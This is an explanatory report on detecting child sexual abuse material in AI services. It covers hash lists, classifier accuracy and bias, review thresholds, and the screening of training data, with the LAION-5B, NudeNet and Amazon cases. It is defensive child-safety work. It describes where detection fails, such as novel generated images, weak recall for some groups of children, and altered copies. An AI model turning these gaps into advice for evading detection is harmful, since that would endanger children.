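A hashing algorithm that is easy to use can still be too inaccurate for matching. Colourhash, which comes in a popular free software library, gave more than 20,000 photographs the same hash in three cases. A company that chose it for convenience would get a flood of false matches.

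The 50 million pairs are too few to estimate a false-match rate for a working service. Checking one upload against a list of 2.9 million hashes takes 2.9 million comparisons, so 18 uploads involve more comparisons than the whole experiment. Flickr photographs are also an easy test, because false matches in practice should come mainly from pictures with a similar layout, and abuse images may resemble lawful adult pornography more than they resemble holiday photos. The Australian team's results are consistent with this, since the bits of PDQ hashes were less evenly distributed in its abuse images than across all its test images. The team had 322,490 lawful pornographic images but did not report a count of false matches against them, which would be more useful to an AI company than anything in either paper.

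### Whose list to use and how to get it

PDQ's code is free to download, but it doesn't include a list of hashes of known abuse material. These lists come mainly from NCMEC and IWF, and a company should apply to both organizations for access well before launch.

IWF provides its hash list to member companies. Its assessors look at every file and grade its severity, and a separate team checks their assessments, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. When an assessor classes a file as criminal, IWF's software creates the hash automatically. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records that the list gained 317,101 images and videos that year. IWF's *hashing insights* describes Image Intercept as a way to extend the list's reach to companies that are not members. In April 2025, when the list held 2,883,015 hashes, IWF (2025) announced that small businesses and start-ups could block listed images with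 a simple code plug-in.

NCMEC shares its list with technology companies that choose to look for CSAM. It also runs several exchanges where hotlines and companies share hashes. According to IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, IWF has made all its PhotoDNA hashes available there. A company working with NCMEC may therefore not need to get them separately. IWF gives hashes in other formats directly to its members.

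One of NCMEC's lists comes from its Take It Down service, which lets people submit hashes of nude or sexual images of themselves. The service is separate from the US law of the same name. According to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*, NCMEC received more than 166,000 such hashes in 2024. Some of the images show only partial nudity, and not all of them will meet the legal definition of CSAM. So a match is a good reason to block the file, but it is weaker evidence against the user than a match with the verified list.

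Microsoft restricts PhotoDNA to "qualified organizations", according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Vendors such as Thorn sell software that does the matching for the customer, which suits a small team. The buyer should find out which hash lists the service includes, which hash formats it supports and who sets the threshold for a match.

Large companies also build their own lists. Google's *Transparency Report* says the company may hash newly identified CSAM, add the hashes to an internal store and contribute them to NCMEC. A start-up has no such store and depends on hashes that others share, so it should use both main lists if it can.

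### What the audit of NCMEC's list found

Only one list has had a published independent audit of this kind. NCMEC hired the moderation company Concentrix to review all 325,885 videos and 213,037 images on its list. Nine moderators worked at NCMEC's office from October to December 2023, and two of them separately judged each file against the US federal definition. Concentrix (2024) reported that 99.99% of the files met that definition.

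There were 59 exceptions, or about one file in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the definition. Five were cartoons or anime that sexually exploited a child but fell outside the federal law, two were damaged videos that would not play, and in the last two, the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

This is strong evidence that the list contains few gross errors, but weaker evidence that hard cases were classified correctly, because the moderators worked fast. They made more than a million reviews in eight weeks and spent 40% to 65% of their time on them. If all nine worked eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six seconds per review, and most of the files were videos. A few seconds is enough to recognize a picture of a cat, but may not be enough to judge whether somebody is 17 or 19.

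The audit also covered only the list that NCMEC manages, so its result does not carry over to hashes that other companies contribute. It did not measure false matches, which can occur even with a perfectly accurate list when an innocent picture's perceptual hash is close to a listed one.

### Updates, thresholds and wrongly listed files

IWF sends out updates to its list twice a day, according to IWF's *Our Datasets & Services*. Companies should fetch them automatically, at least daily. In 2025 IWF added an average of nearly 870 files a day, so a company that downloaded the list only in January would have missed everything added after that. Companies should also recheck stored files as the list grows, because a picture that matched nothing when first checked may have been added since.

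The threshold should depend on what the company does with a match. Dropping an innocent picture from a training set of a billion has almost no effect, so a company can use the full 31 bits there and exclude every file that matches. More care is needed when a match could suspend somebody's account. A company could sensibly block every upload within 31 bits but suspend accounts automatically only for the closest matches, and have trained staff check the others. Going far above 31 is not worthwhile. Dalins and colleagues found that catching the more heavily altered copies would take a threshold near 60, which would produce more false matches and slow down searches.

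For each match, the company should record the list, the listed hash, the algorithm and the distance between the two hashes. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether an innocent picture was flagged because of a false match or a wrong listing, which have different remedies. If the picture's hash is 28 bits from that of a correctly listed file, the company may need a lower threshold. If the picture is identical to the listed file, the listing itself may be wrong.

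In that second case the company should send the hash to the organisation that runs the list, which can check it against the original file. Until the organisation answers, the company can keep blocking the file but stop taking automatic action against accounts because of that hash. If the organisation removes the entry, the company should delete its own copy and lift any suspension that was based on it. This requires software that processes removals as well as additions. Hashes are also copied between lists and into companies' private stores, so a correction at the source may not reach every copy.

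Legal definitions also differ between countries. NCMEC's auditors applied the US definition, while IWF grades material under UK law, which prohibits some drawings that US CSAM law does not cover. A listing can therefore be correct for one country and wrong for another, which is another reason to record each hash's source.

### Training data, uploads and outputs

Matching removes known abuse images from training data before a model can learn from them. Researchers used it, among other methods, to find such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of pictures. A company should repeat the check with the current list of known material before each new training run, even on data that passed before.

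Matching is most useful on uploads, the source of so many of the AI-linked reports to NCMEC, because a list can catch files that are already in circulation. The check has to run before the model processes the file, or the company may generate a new abuse image from an old one. It should cover every way a file can arrive, including profile pictures, reference images and the photographs that some products use to train a personalised model.

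The UK's November 2026 rules would require pornography services to use hash matching from February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026). An AI image service that lets users share pornography should check whether the rules apply to it.

Matching catches very little when applied to a model's outputs. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* points out that perceptual hashes measure how similar two pictures are, not what they depict. If an offender generates a new image of Olivia, a victim whose old photographs are still in circulation, an analyst may recognise her face, but the pose, light and background are new, so the hash is different. Matching can work when a model reproduces a training image almost exactly or an editing tool changes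 an uploaded picture only slightly, though in the second case the upload check should already have stopped the file.

Hash lists help after a generated image has spread. Once the Internet Watch Foundation has confirmed the image as criminal and added its hash, other services can block copies of it. But the tool that made the image will usually produce a different one next time, which won't match anything on the list. Checking outputs against the list takes few resources, but a company's report of no matches shows almost nothing about what its model generates.

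## Detecting abuse images that are on no list

A company needs an image classifier to find abuse images that match nothing on a hash list. The classifier scores the content of each image, and the software flags every image that scores above a threshold the company chooses. A flag is weaker evidence than a match with a verified list, because no trained person has yet looked at the image.

Most developers cannot legally hold the abuse images they would need to train and test a classifier for unlisted images. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, calls the restrictions "ethical and necessary" but adds that they make safety tools harder to develop and assess.

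### Two ways to build a classifier

*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that companies use. One is to train a model on confirmed abuse material with the help of an organisation that is allowed to hold it. The other is to combine a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age, and treat a high score from both as a sign of CSAM.

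A Polish project used the first method. Experts at NASK-Dyżurnet, a public agency whose staff work with illegal material every day, collected and labelled the images, according to *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024). The researchers used those labels to decide which categories the system should recognise. They then tried both a single neural network that judges the whole picture and region-based networks that examine parts of it. The law also barred them from publishing the abuse images that the system had missed, though they could show neutral images and adult pornography that it had wrongly flagged.

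Training on real abuse material teaches a model signs of abuse that nudity and age cannot capture. François and colleagues give the examples of images where the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. But the developer depends on a partner's permission and collection. If that collection has few images of one kind, the classifier will probably be worse at finding them.

The combined method requires no abuse material, since a developer can train the nudity model on lawful adult images and the age model on ordinary photographs. But it flags an image only if both models detect what they are looking for, so it misses any abuse image that either model misses. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that the best method of detecting children in pictures caught only 94% of them. If a nudity model caught 95% of explicit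 images and the two models' errors were unrelated, together they would catch about 89% of explicit images of children. The figure is likely to be lower for abuse images that hide the face.

The combined method also wrongly flags some lawful pictures. It may flag a picture of a 20-year-old who looks young, or a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three widely used nudity models wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The models' errors also varied with skin tone.

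For most companies, a classifier trained on confirmed material is the better choice for checking uploads. The combined method is useful as an extra filter on an image generator's outputs, because a company can refuse to show any picture that looks sexual and seems to include a young person without deciding whether it is illegal.

A general moderation tool may do neither job. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a free model that accepts text and images and has a category for sexual content involving minors. That category works only on text, and the model gives it a score of 0 when it receives an image alone. A developer who took the 0 to mean "no abuse found" would have no check on images. OpenAI also tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this model.

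### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new image classifier built to detect CSAM. A model card explains how a developer trained a model, what the model is for and how well it works. ROOST calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The classifier is free, but organisations must apply for access and show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

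OpenAI trained the classifier on real abuse material. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's partnership with NCMEC gave it access-controlled data from past cases for training and testing. The model card describes the classifier's architecture, category definitions and data composition.

The card also covers deduplication, the removal of repeated images from the data. This matters because abuse images circulate in many copies and in series taken minutes apart. If one picture from a series is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the classifier may do well on the test because it was trained on a nearly identical picture. A company buying any classifier should ask how the vendor kept the training and test data apart.

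OpenAI tested the classifier offline and online. The offline test used labelled images that the classifier had not seen in training. The labels let OpenAI count the abusive images the classifier missed and calculate its recall. The card gives results for photographs and for AI-generated material, and breaks them down by the child's estimated age, race and sex. The online test used real traffic, where nobody knows in advance which images are abusive.

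### Which children the classifier misses

The classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the CSAM labeled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images of Black children and 9.7% to 15.5% of those of children from the other groups. If the test images resemble those in circulation, the signal is two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abuse image of a Black child as one of a child from another of these groups.

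A company's own recall therefore depends on where its users are. If 80% of the abuse images on a service showed Black children, and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall recall would be about 66%. A company launching in Lagos or Kingston should plan for recall near that figure.

The card does not establish why the gap exists. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the cause could be skin tone, lighting or something else about the pictures in each group. They expect OpenAI to investigate the cause, and they expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

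Other tools may have the same problem. According to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, researchers including Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol found that existing CSAM detection tools often do worse on victims from underrepresented backgrounds. A customer who switched to a vendor that publishes no figures by race would have no way to tell whether the gap had widened, narrowed or stayed the same.

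To miss fewer abuse images of Black children, a company can lower the threshold for all images, which also produces more false flags, or run a second classifier trained on different data. A separate threshold for Black children is not sensible, because the software would first have to guess the race of everyone in every upload. The company should also have someone look at images that users report, even if the classifier gave them low scores.

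ROOST says the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children. A high average recall could hide this, so anyone comparing classifiers should ask for results by age group.

OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A company could split a video into still frames and check each one, but the more frames it checks, the more likely it is to flag an innocent video. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one innocent image in 100,000 and checks a one-minute clip once a second. If errors on the 60 frames were independent, it would wrongly flag about one innocent clip in 1,700. The real rate should be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the published figures for still images may not apply to video.

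### Why most flags can be wrong

If a service receives 10 million uploads, of which 100 are abusive, a classifier with 90% recall finds 90 of the 100. The number of innocent images it flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Abusive images flagged | Innocent images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
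| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent images, more than 99% of its flags are wrong. For 90% of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag only one in every million innocent images.

The assumed prevalence of one abusive image in 100,000 is realistic. Thorn's *2025 impact report* says that customers processed 415.3 billion files and found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or about 1.3 per 100,000. This count may include innocent files and leaves out any that the tools missed. Services also differ widely, and an image generator that attracts offenders could have a much higher prevalence than a shop's product-photo editor.

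Scores can mislead for the same reason. Suppose half the images in a test set are abusive, and 95% of the images that score 0.95 are abusive. At that score, abusive images outnumber innocent ones by 19 to 1. On the hypothetical service, however, innocent uploads outnumber abusive ones by about 100,000 to 1, so among uploads that score 0.95, innocent images would outnumber abusive ones by about 5,000 to 1. Someone who read 0.95 as "95% likely to be CSAM" could suspend thousands of innocent people.

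### What the results on real traffic show

OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52 flags instead of 100 raises precision by a factor of 1.9.

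The images came from ChatGPT, and AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) describes the test as an initial evaluation. Reducing human review is valuable because reviewers see fewer innocent users' pictures and can reach the abusive ones sooner. But the classifier's precision cannot be inferred from a doubling alone, since it might have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

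The classifier could find "about as many" and still miss most of the abuse on ChatGPT. On the hypothetical service above, 10 abusive images remain among the nearly 10 million that the classifier did not flag, so a reviewer would have to look through about a million to find one. This makes recall very hard to measure on real traffic, and comparing two tools leaves out any abuse that both miss.

The 48% is not evidence that OpenAI's classifier is better than Thorn's, because Newsroom America refers only to OpenAI's "existing tool", which could mean Thorn's classifier, OpenAI's own models or some combination. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says the company has used Thorn's classifier on uploads, alongside its own models.

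Three companies tested the new classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video models for other developers, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. That precision is impressive for such rare material, but it covers only the highest-scoring images and does not measure how many abusive images scored lower. It also depends on how much abuse material fal receives. In the worked example, a false-positive rate of 0.001% gave a precision of 47%. A classifier with a false-positive rate a hundred times higher would reach the same precision on a service with a hundred times as much abuse material.

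At invideo AI, a video-generation company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is weaker evidence about the classifier, because a ban also depends on the company's rules and on what else its staff know about the account. SafetyKit, which automates content review for online platforms, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure is the classifier's recall, which could be 90% even if it also flagged many innocent cartoons, so a company that handles a lot of animation should also ask for the false-positive rate.

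All three results come from partners that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI published the results in its launch material. They are good reasons to try the classifier, but another company cannot use them to predict its own precision.

### A separate signal for AI-generated images

The new classifier also estimates whether suspected CSAM is AI-generated. OpenAI says that no other widely available classifier has a specific signal for this. The signal could help with the many reports NCMEC receives that lack information on how AI was involved. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that some platforms label an image as AI-generated only when they are confident or when their own service made it, while others label inconsistently or not at all. Without a label, police lose a chance to decide which cases are most urgent.

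The signal is most useful for uploads, because a company already knows that an image its own model has just produced is AI-generated, and should say so in its report without running a classifier.

Wrongly labelling a photograph of a real child as synthetic could do serious harm, because police may then put the case aside. Even a correct label does not rule out a child who needs help, because the picture may be an altered photograph of a real victim. AI editing can also remove details that investigators would use to find the child. A company should therefore pass the label on as an estimate from a named tool, and should not use it to decide whether to block or report an image.

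### Google's and Thorn's classifiers

François and colleagues counted fewer than five classifiers on the market before OpenAI released its own. Platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use for novel material overwhelmingly name Google's Content Safety API or Thorn's Safer.

Google's tool assigns each image or video a priority for human review, and a higher priority means that the file is more likely to contain CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. A company with too few reviewers for its queue can therefore check the most likely cases first. The ranking does not show what share of high-priority files contain CSAM, so the company has to work that out from its own reviews.

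Thorn offers its image and video classifier for screening training data, inputs and outputs. Its models learn from data that includes abuse material from "trusted sources", according to its product page, *CSAM Detection from Experts in Child Safety Technology*. Customers can run the software on their own servers, so they share less data with an outside company. The page gives no figures for precision, recall or performance by race.

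Customers can also use Thorn's classifier through Hive, a company that sells moderation software. Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains that the software first turns each image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and permanently deletes its copy of the file. The classifier then uses the embedding to return a score between 0 and 1 for each class. Hive therefore does not accumulate CSAM, but the customer still has the original file and has to deal with it.

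Neither Google nor Thorn has published a model card for its classifier, so OpenAI's tool has the best public evidence, though it is not necessarily the most accurate. A better classifier may look worse if its vendor reports 61.3% recall for one group while another vendor reports nothing. A company that needs to check video should still consider Google's and Thorn's tools first, since both accept it, and ask each vendor for results on video.

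### The case for publishing a model card

François and colleagues argue that a safety team cannot use a classifier properly without knowing where it fails. A team that knows its tool is weak on certain images can add another safeguard or send more of those images to reviewers. Without that information, teams set the wrong thresholds and assign too many or too few reviewers. In their experience, organisations often abandon child-safety tools because they cannot evaluate the tools or work out how to integrate them.

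The racial gap in OpenAI's results supports this argument. Customers could hardly have found the gap themselves, since they would have needed a large, labelled set of abuse images. Rodriguez and colleagues also say that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. It will do so here only if OpenAI and its data partners act on the result.

Developers have had several reasons not to publish, although most accounts of those reasons come from people who want them to. One is fear of criticism or legal liability, because an honest card shows that the tool misses abused children. Another is that offenders might use the information to avoid detection. Developers also lack a shared test, so the first to publish has no competitor's figures to compare with its own. François and colleagues call this last problem a "tragedy of first movers". Customers have so few products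 to choose from that developers face little commercial pressure to overcome it.

The concern about offenders deserves some weight. François and colleagues respond with a computer security principle that a system should have several layers of defence and not rely on secrecy alone. This is a persuasive argument for publishing overall error rates, which customers need and which give an offender little practical help. It is less persuasive for publishing exact thresholds or the classifier's parameters, but a model card does not have to include those.

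One proposal to address the lack of a shared test is for NCMEC or IWF to run closed evaluation servers. The organisation would keep a set of verified images on a secure system, and developers would submit their classifiers to it. Each developer would get back results in a standard format, broken down by type of material and by group, without handling any of the images. The test set would need regular additions, because results on old photographs are a poor guide to performance on images from the newest generators. It would also need enough images of each group. If it included few Black children, for example, the results for them would be uncertain.

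Outside evaluation has happened before on a small scale. The UK government funded five prototype tools to protect children on end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, and asked REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harm, to assess them. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes this as the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. Because the evaluation covered prototypes, it cannot help a company choose between the classifiers now on sale.

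ROOST has begun a study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are, and OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card. Rebecca Portnoff, ROOST's first scientific fellow, leads the study. IWF's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, a profile that may be out of date, lists her as Thorn's vice president of data science and AI. She knows the technology well, but Thorn sells one of the main tools that such a study would need to assess. ROOST has an interest too, because it has built OpenAI's and Google's classifiers into its own review software, and its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote both articles in favour of model cards. These ties don't make the study unsound, but ROOST should publish its methods and say who had access to the results before publication.

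### Setting thresholds and planning human review

A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more abuse. Suppose the hypothetical service raises its threshold, which cuts the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% and recall from 90% to 75%. It then avoids about 9,900 false flags but misses 15 more abusive images. As with hash matching, the right choice depends on what happens to a flagged image.

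A low threshold makes sense for an image generator's outputs. If the software wrongly withholds one innocent picture in a thousand, the user can try again. A company can tolerate that many mistakes even if it cannot afford to have someone review every withheld picture. It should give reviewers the highest-scoring images first, along with accounts whose outputs the software blocks repeatedly.

Uploads need more care because, even at a precision of 47%, automatic suspension would punish more innocent users than guilty ones. The software can hold the image back immediately, but a trained reviewer should confirm what it shows before the company acts against the account. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* likewise recommends human review of high-confidence or high-severity flags, with tools that limit how much harmful material reviewers see.

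The amount of review depends on the number of uploads as well as on precision. At 30 seconds an image, the 10,090 flags in the first row of the table would take 84 hours to review, and the 190 in the third row about an hour and a half. A small service with 10,000 uploads a day would get only about ten false flags daily at the 0.1% rate. Nearly all its flags would be wrong, but one person could check them in five minutes. Small companies can therefore often review all the flags from a lower threshold than large companies can, and should use one to catch more abuse.

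Small services will find it harder to measure how well the classifier works. If one upload in 100,000 is an abuse image, a service with 10,000 uploads a day receives one about every ten days, so it would need many months of reviews to estimate the classifier's precision reliably. Until then, it can estimate precision from the vendor's recall and false-positive rate and a cautious guess at how common abuse images are among its own uploads. A large service can measure precision directly by running the classifier for a trial period and having reviewers check samples of flags from several score ranges. It can then choose the lowest threshold that produces no more flags than its staff can review.

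The company should repeat these checks whenever the vendor changes the model. OpenAI warns that rules based on scores from its general moderation tool may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model. Rules based on a CSAM classifier's scores may need the same. An image that scored 0.8 under the old version might score 0.6 under the new one, and a threshold of 0.7 would then let it through.

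## Screening training data before a model is trained

Screening training data keeps abuse images out of what a model learns and keeps the company from unknowingly storing CSAM. A data scientist at Thorn, quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), says anyone who collects a large part of the internet will collect abuse material with it.

### The procedure

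Thorn's measures for training data, with some additions, come to eight steps.

1. Record where every file came from. Keep the web address, the download date and the name of any dataset that supplied the file, and keep this record attached through every later stage. Without the address, nobody can ask the website's host to remove the original.
2. Leave out addresses and sites known for abuse material. IWF supplies a list of such addresses, and Thorn also points to blocking resources from INTERPOL.
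3. Match the remaining files against hash lists of known material, with exact hashes first and perceptual hashes second. Use more than one list. If a dataset comes with hashes already computed, run the exact check before downloading any pictures.
4. Run a classifier trained on confirmed CSAM over whatever is left, to find images that are on no list.
5. Remove every duplicate of a confirmed image, then search for its near neighbours, the pictures whose content is most similar, and remove those too.
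6. Report and preserve what the law requires. Developers that US federal law obliges to report CSAM must also preserve it. The company should take the file out of the training set at once, but should not destroy it before finding out whether it must keep a copy in restricted storage. If the file came from somebody else's dataset, the company should also tell the people who maintain it.
7. Write down which lists and tools the company used, on what date and at what thresholds, and how many files it removed and reported. Train the staff who handle the data.
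8. Repeat all of this for fine-tuning data and for any user data that goes into training. A match in user data leads to somebody's account, so it needs more care than a match in a picture from the open web.

The second step misses abuse images on sites that few companies would exclude entirely. Researchers traced such images in the LAION-5B dataset to large social networks and blog hosts. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* adds that a high percentage came from sites devoted to teenage models or nudity, which a company can exclude without losing anything it needs.

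Large platforms check uploads, but they often started years after they opened, and an image may be added to a hash list long after it was posted. A web crawl collects old posts along with new ones, so the third step is still necessary even for sources that scan uploads.

### How researchers searched LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, built the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each of its 5.85 billion entries has a link to an image, the image's caption and some computed values, including a score for how likely the image is to be unsuitable for viewing at work. The dataset doesn't include the images, so developers download them themselves. Stability AI and its partners used parts of the dataset to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

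The best evidence about what the dataset contained comes from *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) by David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researched the misuse of technology. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the project followed a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found an entry whose caption seemed to describe child exploitation. Champandard also noticed that somebody had flagged a suspicious entry to the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2022. An engineer who had worked on the dataset replied seven months later.

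Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about the method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Stanford had access to an online version of PhotoDNA that takes a web address, fetches the image and reports whether it matches known abuse material. By default the service accepted about five requests a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.

The team began with the entries most likely to be abusive, judging by their captions and "unsafe" scores. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about one in 180 in the dataset.

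When PhotoDNA found a match, Stanford sent the image's web address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images. Its staff confirmed or rejected each match. Stanford then used the confirmed images as starting points for its next search. Thiel pointed out that a mistakenly included image, such as a photograph of a toaster, would have spoiled the results of that search.

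That next search used the pictures' embeddings. Pictures with similar content have similar embeddings, so software can start from one confirmed image and retrieve the entries with the closest embeddings. In the first segment of one part of the dataset, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, or about one in 22. They included 43 distinct images, some appearing up to eight times.

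Stanford also ran Thorn's classifier on images that PhotoDNA had not matched and passed the addresses of the highest-scoring images to the Canadian Centre. It then compared exact hashes in the dataset's records with a list from NCMEC. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that the researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre. A company can copy most of this design, because software does the searching and only an authorised body views the images.

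### Why the count was too low

The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 were not confirmed but may still be abuse material.

Thiel's report calls the result "a significant undercount" for four reasons: the industry's hash lists are incomplete, many images had gone offline, the researchers did not have the original pictures that LAION had processed, and the classifier behind the "unsafe" scores made mistakes. The team used those scores to choose which entries to check, so an abuse image with a low score could easily have been among the billions that nobody checked.

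About 30% of the links that Stanford tried were dead. If dead links were as likely as live ones to have led to abuse material, the original total would have been about 43% higher than the number found. Thiel expected dead links to be more likely to have led to it, because websites take such images down. He said his gut feeling was that the true figure was two to five times what he had found.

LAION had filtered the data before release. Its software compared each image with a set of words for unwanted content, but some of the words were poorly chosen. One was a term for being under age, a legal status that an image model has not really learned to recognise. Thiel says that LAION could have removed all the known material during collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. That is probably too optimistic, since hash matching misses some altered copies, but the tools to remove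 most of the material already existed.

### How LAION made a cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. Deleting the harmful rows and releasing a corrected version would have been risky, because many people still had the old version and could compare the two to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel began the project hoping to clean the dataset but came to doubt that anyone could safely publish a corrected copy.

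LAION compared exact hashes of the images behind its links with lists from its partners, without opening any of the links (LAION, 2024). The hashes had been computed in early 2023 for an unrelated security study.

| Who supplied the hashes | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
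| Total after removing overlaps | | 2,236 |

These results strongly support using several lists. A developer who relied on IWF's list alone would have found fewer than 1% of the 2,236 links. The IWF and Canadian lists together account for at most 1,147, so at least 1,089 links matched only Stanford's hashes. Stanford's short list matched so many because it came from searching this same dataset with perceptual hashes, neighbour searches and a classifier. Exact matching alone would have missed about half of what LAION eventually removed.

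The figure of 2,236 links is an upper bound only for images that the partners already knew and that matched exactly. It does not cover resized copies or abuse images that were not on any list, both of which are part of Thiel's larger estimate. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls the figure a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. LAION is right, though, that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then.

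LAION hid the removed links by deleting many harmless entries at the same time. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two versions. For the first, it removed about 65 million entries that had an "unsafe" score above 0.95 and contained suspicious keywords. For the second, it removed about 176 million, using a score threshold of 0.45 to take out most sexual content. Roughly one in 29,000 of the entries deleted for the first version linked to suspected abuse material. People who hold old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which entries were dangerous.

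LAION cleaned Re-LAION-5B using lists that date from July 2024, so a company that uses the dataset should screen it again against current lists. The company should also check that each downloaded picture still matches the hash that LAION recorded, because the owner of a web address can replace the picture there at any time.

### NudeNet, a dataset for building filters

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software that detects nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images are known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 show victims whom the Centre knows or has identified. The images had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. The site removed them after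 the Centre sent it a notice.

That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher concentration than anyone has found in LAION-5B. It is an undercount, because the Centre searched only for material it already knew. A small collection assembled for a sensible purpose can thus contain a higher concentration of abuse material than a crawl of the whole web, especially if it draws on pornography sites and social media. Companies often take fine-tuning data from such collections, so the procedure has to cover that data too.

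The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of these and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. The groups that used the images may have had abuse material on their computers for years. Those that used the classifier relied on software trained on abuse images, even if they never held any themselves. A company that buys a nudity filter to clean its data should ask what data the supplier used to train the filter.

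### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of publicly available files intended for training its models. It compared them with hashes of known abuse material, removed the matches before training and reported them to NCMEC. Amazon's transparency report for that year lists 1,098,047 such reports, nearly all of the 1.1 million that NCMEC attributes to Amazon AI Services.

Investigators could do almost nothing with these reports. The director of NCMEC's CyberTipline told Bloomberg, whose investigation The Star republished in January 2026, that they had little or no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* adds that, according to NCMEC, the reports did not include the file or even its hash. Police therefore had no suspect or victim to look for, and NCMEC had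 no web address to send to a website's host.

Amazon replied that the data came from third parties and that it did not have the missing details. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up a separate reporting channel in 2024. It also told reporters it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

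Amazon then had people review the files. They found that 99.60% of the flags were wrong and confirmed 4,376 files as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files. With an address, NCMEC can ask the host to take the image down. A report about scraped data can usually achieve no more than that, because the company that scraped the image does not know who posted it.

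The original reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it. When the New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, many readers, including staff in the US Senate, took this to mean a huge number of AI-generated images. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending reports that nobody could use and NCMEC for a form that had no way to separate scanned datasets from generated images.

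The CyberTipline's director said other companies had sent only "a handful" of reports about training data, but with enough detail to act on. NCMEC later put the number at more than 12,000, which is hard to reconcile with "a handful" but is still only about 1% of Amazon's total. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

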